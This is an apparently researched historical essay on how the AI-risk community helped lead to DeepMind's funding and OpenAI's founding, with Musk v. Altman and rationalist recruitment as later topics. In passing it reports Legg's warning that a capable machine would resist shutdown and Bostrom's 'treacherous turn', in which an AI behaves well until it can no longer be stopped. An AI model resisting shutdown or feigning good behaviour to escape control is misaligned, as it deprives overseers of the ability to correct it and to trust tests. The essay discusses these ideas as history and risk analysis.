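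A year later it was clear that Thiel feared their success. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules before the end of the world. In a recording of the first lecture obtained by the *Washington Post*, he said that the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason (2025) reports that in the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for a world government to stop science. Thiel thus likened Yudkowsky to the Antichrist in the first lecture and cast him as an unwitting follower in the second.

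Thiel has since repeated the lectures in Rome, in March 2026, and in an essay with Sam Wolfe that July he portrayed the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses fear of catastrophe to justify control over everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He accepts that the theology may be sincere, since Thiel has long studied the thinkers he cites, but thinks it ends the debate, because nobody can bargain in good faith over a regulation that serves the Antichrist.

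The Institute may have won Thiel with a promise of technological progress and lost him when it stopped promising it. His own account supports this, as does the contrast with Tallinn, who came to the Institute because of the danger and went on giving. But two donors are a small sample, and Thiel objected to regulation long before he fell out with Yudkowsky. He might have opposed a treaty to stop AI development even if every talk he heard at the Summit had been about extinction. In that case a blunter message would not have kept him, and the Institute might have lost his support sooner and missed out on his money.

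Thiel's gifts came with no known demand that the Institute play down the danger, and he seems to have left by just stopping his donations. He had also invested in DeepMind by 2015, the year he noticed that his old friends had lost their enthusiasm, and that December he was among the backers of OpenAI.

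## How the Summit network helped DeepMind get started

DeepMind's founders met Thiel in August 2010 through a connection that began in 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at Intelligenesis, a New York start-up where Ben Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine. Shane Legg, a young mathematician from New Zealand who worked there, dates his serious interest in superintelligence to that talk. Yudkowsky still planned to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, so Legg may have heard more about the promise than about the danger.

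### What Legg and Hassabis already wanted

Legg went on to a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a theorist who had described a perfect learning machine that nobody could ever build. It would consider every environment that a computer program could generate, give more weight to the simpler ones, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a measure of intelligence:

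Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, so an agent scores well only if it copes with many different tasks. A brilliant chess program that can do nothing else scores close to zero. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

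Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ends with a warning that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off, whatever its goal. The thesis won the Canadian Singularity Institute's research prize, according to *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?*, a digest of Legg's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2008 he also told Yudkowsky that a project that prioritized safety would probably not finish first. In 2011, when DeepMind was already running, he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number one risk for this century".

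In 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, had run a games studio that closed in 2005, and had just finished a doctorate on memory and imagination. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was about 17. In his late teens Hassabis had read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems, and concluded that computers would one day do whatever a brain can do.

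Hassabis thus did not get his ambition from anyone at the Singularity Institute. *Book review*, a forum post about Mallaby's biography, quotes Mallaby's judgement that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Mallaby adds that Hassabis shared the crowd's assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it. Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, much like the small team Yudkowsky hoped to assemble.

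The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. He had helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and had no technical training.

### Why they needed Thiel

Few investors in 2010 would pay for research into AGI. In a talk at Stanford University (transcript in McDowell 2026), Hassabis described his first pitches to Britain's few venture capitalists. His business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He said the investors were confused, although he and his partners meant it.

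Universities were hardly more welcoming. Legg told the technology reporter Cade Metz, for Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), that a scientist who talked about general AI looked eccentric at best and delusional at worst. So founding a company was partly a way to pursue general AI without the profession's approval. Mallaby believes Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university if he could have.

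Legg and Hassabis wanted a rich investor who enjoyed backing ideas that others thought absurd, and Thiel was the obvious candidate. They offered to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit to reach him. Legg talked about universal measures of intelligence, and Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI". Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

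Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party Thiel held for the speakers at his house. Hassabis expected to have about a minute. He knew Thiel had played chess as a junior, so he left out the business plan and talked about why the game was so good. He thought the secret was the balance between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move so differently that exchanging one for the other creates a lasting tension. Thiel was interested enough to arrange a proper meeting, and agreed to invest about $2.25 million. He wanted the company to move to California, but Hassabis insisted on London.

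### Who persuaded whom

The three main books on the subject emphasise different people. Hagey, whose book is about Sam Altman, pays more attention to Yudkowsky and his introduction. Metz describes two founders who worked out whom they needed and went to find him. Mallaby gives the largest role to Luke Nosek, a PayPal co-founder and partner in Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm.

According to Mallaby, Thiel liked the idea but kept his distance, while Nosek was fully won over. Nosek had enthusiastically backed Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. The other partners saw London as remote, so Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek was the one who "got Founders Fund across the line".

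The books' accounts are compatible if each describes a different step toward the investment. Yudkowsky could get Hassabis a conversation with Thiel, but he could not make a venture firm buy half of a company with no product. Nosek could argue for the investment inside the firm only once it knew about the founders.

The sums also differ less than they seem to. Mallaby's book gives £1.4 million, which was about $2.2 million at late-2010 exchange rates, close to the $2.25 million. Mallaby was presumably rounding when he told Ferriss that Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company.

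Everyone involved told these stories after DeepMind had become famous, and some of the stories share a source. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. Metz also interviewed Hassabis, so the chess conversation's appearance in both books adds little support for it. Yudkowsky's part is better established because people with no reason to flatter him confirm it. *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Mallaby's biography, gives the same sequence: Legg takes Hassabis to the Summit and introduces him to Yudkowsky, who introduces them both to Thiel.

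Jaan Tallinn has corrected a common account of DeepMind's funding. When a forum post named him and Thiel together as the company's funders, he replied that he had not taken part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, and the writer amended the post. At the price Google eventually paid, a 1 per cent stake would be worth $6.5 million, several times what he has given MIRI. DeepMind's first funding came from Thiel's firm, not from the donor who was most worried about AI. Thiel was then more worried that technology was moving too slowly.

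### From the first cheque to Google

The first investment was all the money DeepMind had, Hassabis said at Stanford, and the founders took no salary. They set a learning program to play *Pong*, the simplest of the Atari games, using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. The program could not win a point for what felt like six months, though he thinks it may have been two. With the money running out, he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

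By December 2013 the company had shown that one program, with the same settings throughout, could learn to play seven Atari games and beat earlier methods at six of them. The experiment resembled Legg's measure on a very small scale, since it scored a single agent across several environments.

As the sums grew, Founders Fund's partners asked what DeepMind's product would be. Hassabis thought that anyone who asked this had not understood AGI, which would change every product. According to *Book review*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 that the company was too expensive and too mainstream. Founders Fund pulled out of leading the third round at the last minute, although it still contributed $9.2 million by Mallaby's figures. The founders had hoped for $65 million in all and raised just over $25 million.

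The largest share, $13.6 million, came from Horizons Ventures, which invests the fortune of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Horizons' founder, Solina Chau, had met Hassabis in 2012 and had wanted a bigger stake than DeepMind first offered her. She was not one of the Institute's donors or speakers, so three years after the Summit DeepMind could raise more from an outsider than from Thiel's firm.

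Musk had also invested, through the same network of former PayPal colleagues. His stake was small, but he boasted about it to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Both reviews of Mallaby's book suggest that this brought DeepMind to Google's attention, though the forum review calls it only a "possibly important" cause. Hassabis was spending half his time raising money in California and, according to the Substack *Book Review*, hated it. In January 2014 Google bought the company for a reported $650 million, on terms that included promises about safety. Facebook had offered more. Musk had tried to arrange a rival bid with Nosek, and his anger at losing later helped lead him to OpenAI.

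Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following decade, more than four thousand times Founders Fund's first investment. The early money therefore mattered mostly for its timing and for what it allowed the founders to show.

### Removing one link at a time

Legg would very likely have worked on AGI even if Yudkowsky had not spoken at Intelligenesis, since he had already taken a job with someone who was trying to build it. He also told Patel that he had expected AGI by about 2028 since reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. So something else may have had the same effect as the talk within a year or two.

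It is harder to say whether Legg would have worried as much. Kurzweil was more hopeful than Yudkowsky became, so Legg might have finished Kurzweil's book ambitious but less afraid. However, he might have reached the same worry about shutdown without Yudkowsky's help, by studying Hutter's reward-maximising machine. The early AI risk community may have influenced what kind of founder Legg became more than whether he became one.

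Legg and Hassabis met because they were at the same university, not through the Summit network. Without Legg, though, Hassabis would have been less likely to attend the Summit.

The claim that Yudkowsky created DeepMind by making an introduction at Thiel's house gives him too much credit. Hassabis was already in the room with a prepared remark about chess, and Legg had known Goertzel for ten years. If Yudkowsky had stayed at home, somebody else could have made the introduction that evening, or Hassabis could have walked up to Thiel himself.

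The Summit was a bigger advantage. It let two unknown researchers from London spend a weekend among people who took AGI seriously, and at the end of it they met an investor whom far better-connected founders were trying to reach. They might have reached him another way. Nosek was looking for improbable companies to back, and another AGI start-up, Vicarious, launched in California in February 2011 with money from Founders Fund, Dustin Moskovitz and others. Vicarious raised a further $15 million the next year. Its fundraising makes it likely that someone else would have funded AGI research in 2010. Still, it is weak evidence about DeepMind, because Vicarious's founders were already in California and some of its backers also backed DeepMind.

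Founders Fund also let a partner with a strong conviction invest over colleagues' objections, because Thiel disliked collective decisions. Most venture partnerships vote, so a few doubters can stop an investment, and the partners who found the London location absurd could have stopped this one almost anywhere else. Without Founders Fund, Hassabis would have needed another rich person interested in AGI who either invested alone or had colleagues willing to be overruled.

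By the end of 2012 the search would have been much easier. That autumn a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs, and technology companies began to compete for the few people who understood the method. Chau became interested the same year. But her investment doesn't prove that she would have invested in Thiel's place, because his money had already paid for DeepMind's staff and research programme.

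The Summit's importance to DeepMind's existence depends on the period considered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without the Summit the founders had a one-in-three chance of finding similar money within a year and a nine-in-ten chance of finding it by the end of 2013. Then the Summit made a very large difference to whether DeepMind existed over one year, but only a small difference over three years, when it mainly gave the founders a head start. A delay of one to three years without the Summit seems a fair guess, but nobody can check it.

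Hassabis says he would have found some way to pursue AGI "in academia or wherever" if the company had not worked out. There is no reason to doubt his persistence, and his later career suggests that he never cared much about being a businessman. He left his post as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with his thinking, that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. But a professor with two or three students could not have hired fifty researchers by 2013, and Thiel's money let him work on AGI at that scale years before a university would have.

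Google bought Hinton's small company in March 2013 and was hiring the same sort of people that DeepMind needed. If Hassabis and Legg had started later and still been looking for their first investor then, they might have joined a big company's laboratory as employees. Google could still have ended up with both men, but without a company to sell, they would have had much less power to ask for promises about safety.

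## How Musk and Altman took up AI risk and founded OpenAI

Hassabis was raising money for DeepMind in 2012 when he met Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, at a conference. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes their conversation when Hassabis later visited Musk's rocket factory. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and he invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

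Musk got this warning from a man who was building the technology, wanted investors, and had entered Musk's circle through Thiel, rather than from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. So Musk first heard the argument about AI risk as a reason to invest in an AI company. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return.

### Google buys DeepMind

A few weeks after the canteen conversation, Musk described DeepMind to Google's Larry Page, an old friend he often stayed with. Musk kept raising the dangers of AI in their late-night talks, and Page kept dismissing them. Isaacson places their fiercest argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. He thought that a machine's consciousness, if it had one, would be worth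 as much as a person's. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

At the end of 2013, Musk and Nosek tried to arrange a rival bid for DeepMind. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet, and Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". After Google bought DeepMind anyway, Page agreed to create a safety council with Musk as a member, but it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided that it was a sham.

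By early 2014, Musk therefore believed that advanced AI might destroy humanity and that Page, the man most likely to own it, did not mind that risk. The community had contributed indirectly to the first belief. Musk formed the second through his friendship with Page, months before Bostrom's book came out.

### Bostrom's book and its readers

Sam Altman came to the subject hopeful about AI. In February 2014, the month he was chosen to run Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups, he published a short blog post, *AI*. He wrote that AI, like any new technology, probably would not work, but that AGI would be the biggest development in technology ever if it did. He was interested in whether it could succeed and left its dangers aside.

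Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press that July. He thinks that if a machine improves itself quickly, a single project could plausibly gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it control the world's future. He also describes a "treacherous turn". A weak machine can best win its builders' trust by behaving well, whatever its goals are, and it can pursue those goals openly once nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the builders would have to solve what Bostrom calls the control problem before the machine became powerful.

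In early August Musk wrote on Twitter that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and suggested national or international regulation. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. Two months later he recommended the book at a conference in China.

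Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably spread so widely in part because executives were more comfortable quoting an Oxford professor than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer whose institute was asking them for money. Musk was already alarmed when the book reached him, so it confirmed his fear and gave him a respectable authority for it. Altman, by contrast, had written about AI without mentioning catastrophe five months before the book appeared. Seven months after it appeared, he was calling superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

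Readers could have found an argument against starting another AI company in the same book. Bostrom discusses a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team that wants to win whatever the risk therefore cuts its safety, and adding teams can make everyone cut more. Enmity increases the danger, because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it. Musk's feelings about Google were a good example of this enmity.

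### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million

The community's most careful attempt to bring researchers and executives together was a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in the first days of January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the year before. It invited academics, people from AI companies and people who had worried about AI for years, including Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Stuart Russell. It kept journalists out so that researchers could discuss extreme risks without their remarks appearing in the press.

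Afterwards the organisers published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" but did not ask anyone to slow down. An accompanying paper listed topics from labour markets and the law of self-driving cars to the control of superintelligence, so a researcher who thought superintelligence far-fetched could still sign. Stephen Hawking, Musk and several thousand others signed the letter. Days later Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications.

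In January 2015, Musk was doing roughly what the community wanted, paying university researchers to study how to make AI safe before anyone built a dangerous system. By the end of the year, he had offered a hundred times as much to a new laboratory that would build powerful AI itself, although he eventually gave it far less.

### Altman's proposal

Altman published a two-part blog post, *Machine Intelligence*, in February and March 2015. In the first part he argued that superhuman machines were more dangerous than an engineered virus, which would probably leave some people alive, and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second he called for government regulation. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers should have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a human should approve each round of a program's self-improvement.

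Altman ended the post by thanking the people who had read his drafts, including MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and especially Dario Amodei. So leading members of the community had seen his argument, including his view of regulation, before he published it. He wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first superhuman machine, and anyone who holds this view has to decide who the good guys are.

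Musk met President Obama in May 2015, explained the danger of AI and proposed regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama understood but was not going to do anything about it.

On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would get start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange among messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

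A month later Altman sent a plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people and aim to create "the first general AI" for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right use was unclear: Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy. Altman had been preparing a letter calling for regulation, and he proposed holding it back until the laboratory was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

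Isaacson writes that Musk turned to Altman after Obama disappointed him. The emails suggest that Altman made the first move, at least in writing, although the two could have talked before. Both men had asked for regulation within the previous year, then prioritized building AI. Musk had seen a president decline to act, but Altman had less reason to be discouraged, since his own letter to the government had not gone out.

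### What separated the founders from the community

Altman and Musk accepted most of the community's argument. They believed that AGI was possible, that it could kill everyone, and that the first project to build it might shape the future. Yudkowsky and his colleagues also argued that nobody knew how to control such a machine, so a well-meaning owner would lose control of it just as a selfish one would. They thought the world needed to solve the control problem first and that, until it did, each additional competitor made a disaster more likely.

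Altman reasons differently in his email. He argues that AI is coming whatever anyone does, that Google is likely to build it first, and that Google's leaders care too little about safety or would keep the power for themselves. He concludes that a better group should get there before Google. Each step is plausible, but the first is weaker than it looks. Even if humanity will build AGI eventually, a new laboratory with famous backers can bring the date forward.

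Musk and Altman often worried about a person or company that controlled AGI and abused it, while Yudkowsky worried about a machine that nobody controlled. Some made-up figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that engineers have a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, and that a controlled one turns out well 50 per cent of the time under a bad owner and 90 per cent under a good one. Replacing the bad owner raises the chance of a good outcome from 10 to 18 per cent. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and the chance of control falls to 10 per cent, the chance of a good outcome drops to 9 per cent, slightly worse than under the bad owner without the race. If the chance of control starts at 80 per cent, the good owner raises the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 72 per cent, and it would still be 63 per cent if a race cut the chance of control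 to 70 per cent.

A person therefore has a reason to found a laboratory if they think AI will be fairly easy to control, but almost none if they think it will be very hard. Neither Altman nor Musk gave a reason in the 2015 emails for thinking it would be easy. They wrote about Google, governance and hiring, and treated safety as something a responsible board would look after.

But the founders' reasoning resembled the Institute's own small-team plan, which also assumed that the character of the first builder could decide the outcome. The plan required the builder to know how to make the machine safe before building it, but Altman dropped that condition.

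### From the first dinner to the launch

In the summer of 2015 Musk and Altman held a small dinner near Palo Alto to discuss the project. According to Isaacson, they debated whether a few AI systems under large corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and concluded that many were better because they would check one another. Musk wanted the code to be open, like the Linux operating system, so that no person or company could control AI. Such checks could work if the systems were of similar strength, but if one can quickly outgrow the rest, as Bostrom feared, the others cannot restrain it.

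The founders then needed money and people. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists among the trial exhibits an October email in which Altman proposed a budget starting with $100 million from Musk. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" and doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would join, since Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the new laboratory released anything dangerous. Gates had praised the same book as Musk and accepted the same danger, but he was not among the donors OpenAI named in December.

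Musk sounded more committed in November, when he told Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then "action should follow belief", even if that meant less time for SpaceX and Tesla. He suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Greg Brockman, the former technology chief of the payments company Stripe, sent him a draft announcement that gave the funding as $100 million. Musk replied that this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

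They did not provide it, and neither did he. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The hardest person to hire was Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped build the network that won the 2012 image recognition contest. Fortune (2023) gives his salary at OpenAI as $1.9 million. OpenAI offered most of the founding team $175,000 each, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. On 11 December, launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team large counteroffers and was "literally cornering people" at the main machine learning conference. He asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay.

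OpenAI launched that afternoon as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Musk, Altman, Thiel and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In its announcement, it warned of how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. The same day, the journalist Steven Levy published an interview with Musk and Altman in which he asked whether making AI open would help an evil genius. Musk answered that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

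### Two objections from the community

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog six days later. He argued that openness reduces the danger of one owner seizing too much power, but that if everyone can use the latest design, someone careless will always run it before anyone knows how to control it. He thought this risk outweighed the benefit if progress might come in a sudden leap and control might be hard.

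The founders read this argument. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the argument fairly, then wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he said, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Until then, sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

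Sutskever had an answer to the worry that a villain would copy OpenAI's work but none to the worry about speed, because a laboratory that keeps its results to itself can still frighten its rivals into hurrying. Musk's messages show how that happens. In February he put the chance that DeepMind would succeed within two or three years at more than 10 per cent, told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and approved whatever pay was needed to hire the best people. Sutskever was much calmer, replying that the field still lacked key ideas.

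Yudkowsky was harsher than Alexander. In a Twitter thread some years later, he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for how hard the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought the people building AI had begun to cooperate, and that Musk had turned the issue into who should own it. He also blamed Musk for spreading the idea that everybody needed their own "demon", which made anyone who wanted fewer of them look like an enemy of openness.

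This is partly true. The Puerto Rico conference had brought Musk and the leaders of DeepMind together, and eleven months later they were bidding for the same researchers. But the cooperation Yudkowsky mourned consisted mainly of a letter that bound nobody and a council that met once. Musk had also tried to keep DeepMind from Google a year before the conference, so the rivalry was older than OpenAI, though OpenAI's launch made it more expensive and drew in more people.

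### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk stopped funding OpenAI in 2017 and left its board in 2018, after he and the other founders failed to agree on who would control a for-profit version. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of stealing a charity. A trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the founders had to explain under oath why they had started OpenAI.

Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist", according to *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and arrived at an open-source non-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his claim that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time.

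The dates do not fit this story well. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a *New York Times* history of the rivalry by Cade Metz and colleagues, places the insult at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two years later than Isaacson does. By then Musk had already agreed to Altman's proposal. If Isaacson's date is right, Musk waited two years after the insult, and tried a rival bid, a safety council and a meeting with the president, before he helped found OpenAI. The quarrel may well have hardened his view of Google, but it was not enough on its own to lead him to do so.

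Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also told the jury that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, is for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to his emails from before the launch. In November 2015 he had written that a non-profit did not seem the best structure and that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. That month he also suggested an independent charity, so he had not settled on a structure.

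On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It took about 90 minutes (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*), and the judge adopted its advisory verdict as her own, so no one has ruled on whether the founders broke a promise. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and said he would appeal. The judgment still stood that July. By then xAI had taken an appeal to a higher court, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), but in a separate case about trade secrets.

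### Fear of Google, ambition and AI risk

Google appears in the founding emails far more often than any technical alignment problem. Altman's first message is about beating Google, and Musk's later ones are full of references to DeepMind. Fear of Google was the most visible cause of OpenAI's founding, but neither man started a charity to counter Google's dominance of online search. They feared its lead in AI because they thought AGI might be near and that whoever owned it could control or destroy the world. The AI risk community had done more than anyone else to spread that belief among investors.

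The AI risk community contributed to OpenAI by warning its founders about AI and, unintentionally, by helping DeepMind get started. Without the 2010 Summit, Google might not have owned DeepMind by 2014, and Musk would have had a less obvious rival.

It is harder to tell how much ambition motivated Musk and Altman. Altman wanted to create the *first* general AI, which someone motivated only by caution would not need to do. In 2017 Musk asked for initial control of the company, and a proposed division of shares gave him 51.2 per cent. Brockman and Sutskever told him that although he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", his own terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. This is strong evidence of what Musk wanted in 2017 but weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2015, when he was offering tens of millions of dollars to a charity in which he would own no shares.

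The wish to avert a catastrophe also helped OpenAI recruit. It could not match the salaries at Google and Facebook, so it offered researchers a mission instead. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and Altman said the new employees joked that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Fear of AI therefore helped OpenAI hire people who then made AI more powerful, though this does not make the mission insincere.

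Some of the founders used the community's terms. In notes of a later call about the company's structure, which OpenAI published as part of its case against Musk, Sutskever suggests that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, and "friendly" is Yudkowsky's word. OpenAI thought it was ready to build such a machine, though Yudkowsky had decided in late 2002, about fifteen years earlier, that he was not.

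In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

Altman had reasons to tease Yudkowsky, who was telling the world that OpenAI might kill everyone, and the joke about the prize suggests that Altman enjoyed it. The 2015 emails in the compilation do not mention Yudkowsky. But before Altman wrote to Musk, he had shown his drafts to MIRI's director, recommended Bostrom's book and adopted the community's idea that the first AGI would matter more than any other.

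Without the community, Altman would probably still have backed AI companies, since he was interested in AGI before the book appeared, and Sutskever would have kept building neural networks at Google. But a non-profit devoted to general AI, with Musk's money and a plan for a safety board, seems much less likely to have appeared in 2015. Yudkowsky contributed to that mostly indirectly, through Bostrom, Legg and the people who read Altman's drafts. To say he did "more than anyone else" is too strong, since Hassabis, Sutskever and Musk all did more through their own work or money.

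## Where people recruited through rationalist forums went to work

Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI applies to far more people than the founders and investors who went to the Summit. Most of the people Yudkowsky interested never met him but read him online, often as students, and some later chose careers in AI partly because of his writing.

### From essays to workshops

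In his posts on Overcoming Bias, which readers call the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains, for example, how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives and how to notice that you are arguing towards a conclusion you already want. He repeatedly uses AI as an example of where ordinary intuitions fail. The posts probably helped recruitment, because readers who had learned to trust an argument over respectable opinion were more willing to accept the case for AI risk when almost no professor endorsed it.

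*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reached people who might never have read an essay on probability. In Yudkowsky's version, a scientist raises Harry, who runs experiments to find out how magic works. When Yudkowsky posted the last chapters in 2015, readers in many cities held parties to celebrate.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that took over the Institute's rationality training in 2012, ran multi-day workshops where people practised these habits together. CFAR and MIRI also ran a summer fellowship and workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Fellows spent weeks on MIRI's research problems, which let MIRI's staff see whom they wanted to hire.

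Larger training programmes have since taken over much of this work. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. For summer 2026 MATS offered fellows twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. About three quarters of its fellows stay on for another six to twelve months. Many of the mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so company researchers help choose and train the fellows.

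MATS no longer recruits only from the forums. It advertised its autumn 2026 programme on a mailing list for researchers who study large collections of text, and few of its alumni had done a similar fellowship before. A count of MATS alumni therefore includes people who have never read LessWrong.

### What recruits said had influenced them

In an early survey that asked effective altruists how they had heard of the movement, LessWrong was the most common answer. But the organisers had advertised the survey on LessWrong, and they thought they had reached a larger share of its readers than of other effective altruists. The forum's share of newcomers later fell. By 2018 and 2019 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours was bringing in 17 per cent of them. In the 2020 survey, which had roughly 2,000 respondents, Rethink Priorities found that 16.3 per cent had first heard of effective altruism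 from someone they knew and 12.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours. Respondents rated global poverty above every other cause, so the figures are weak evidence about who goes into AI.

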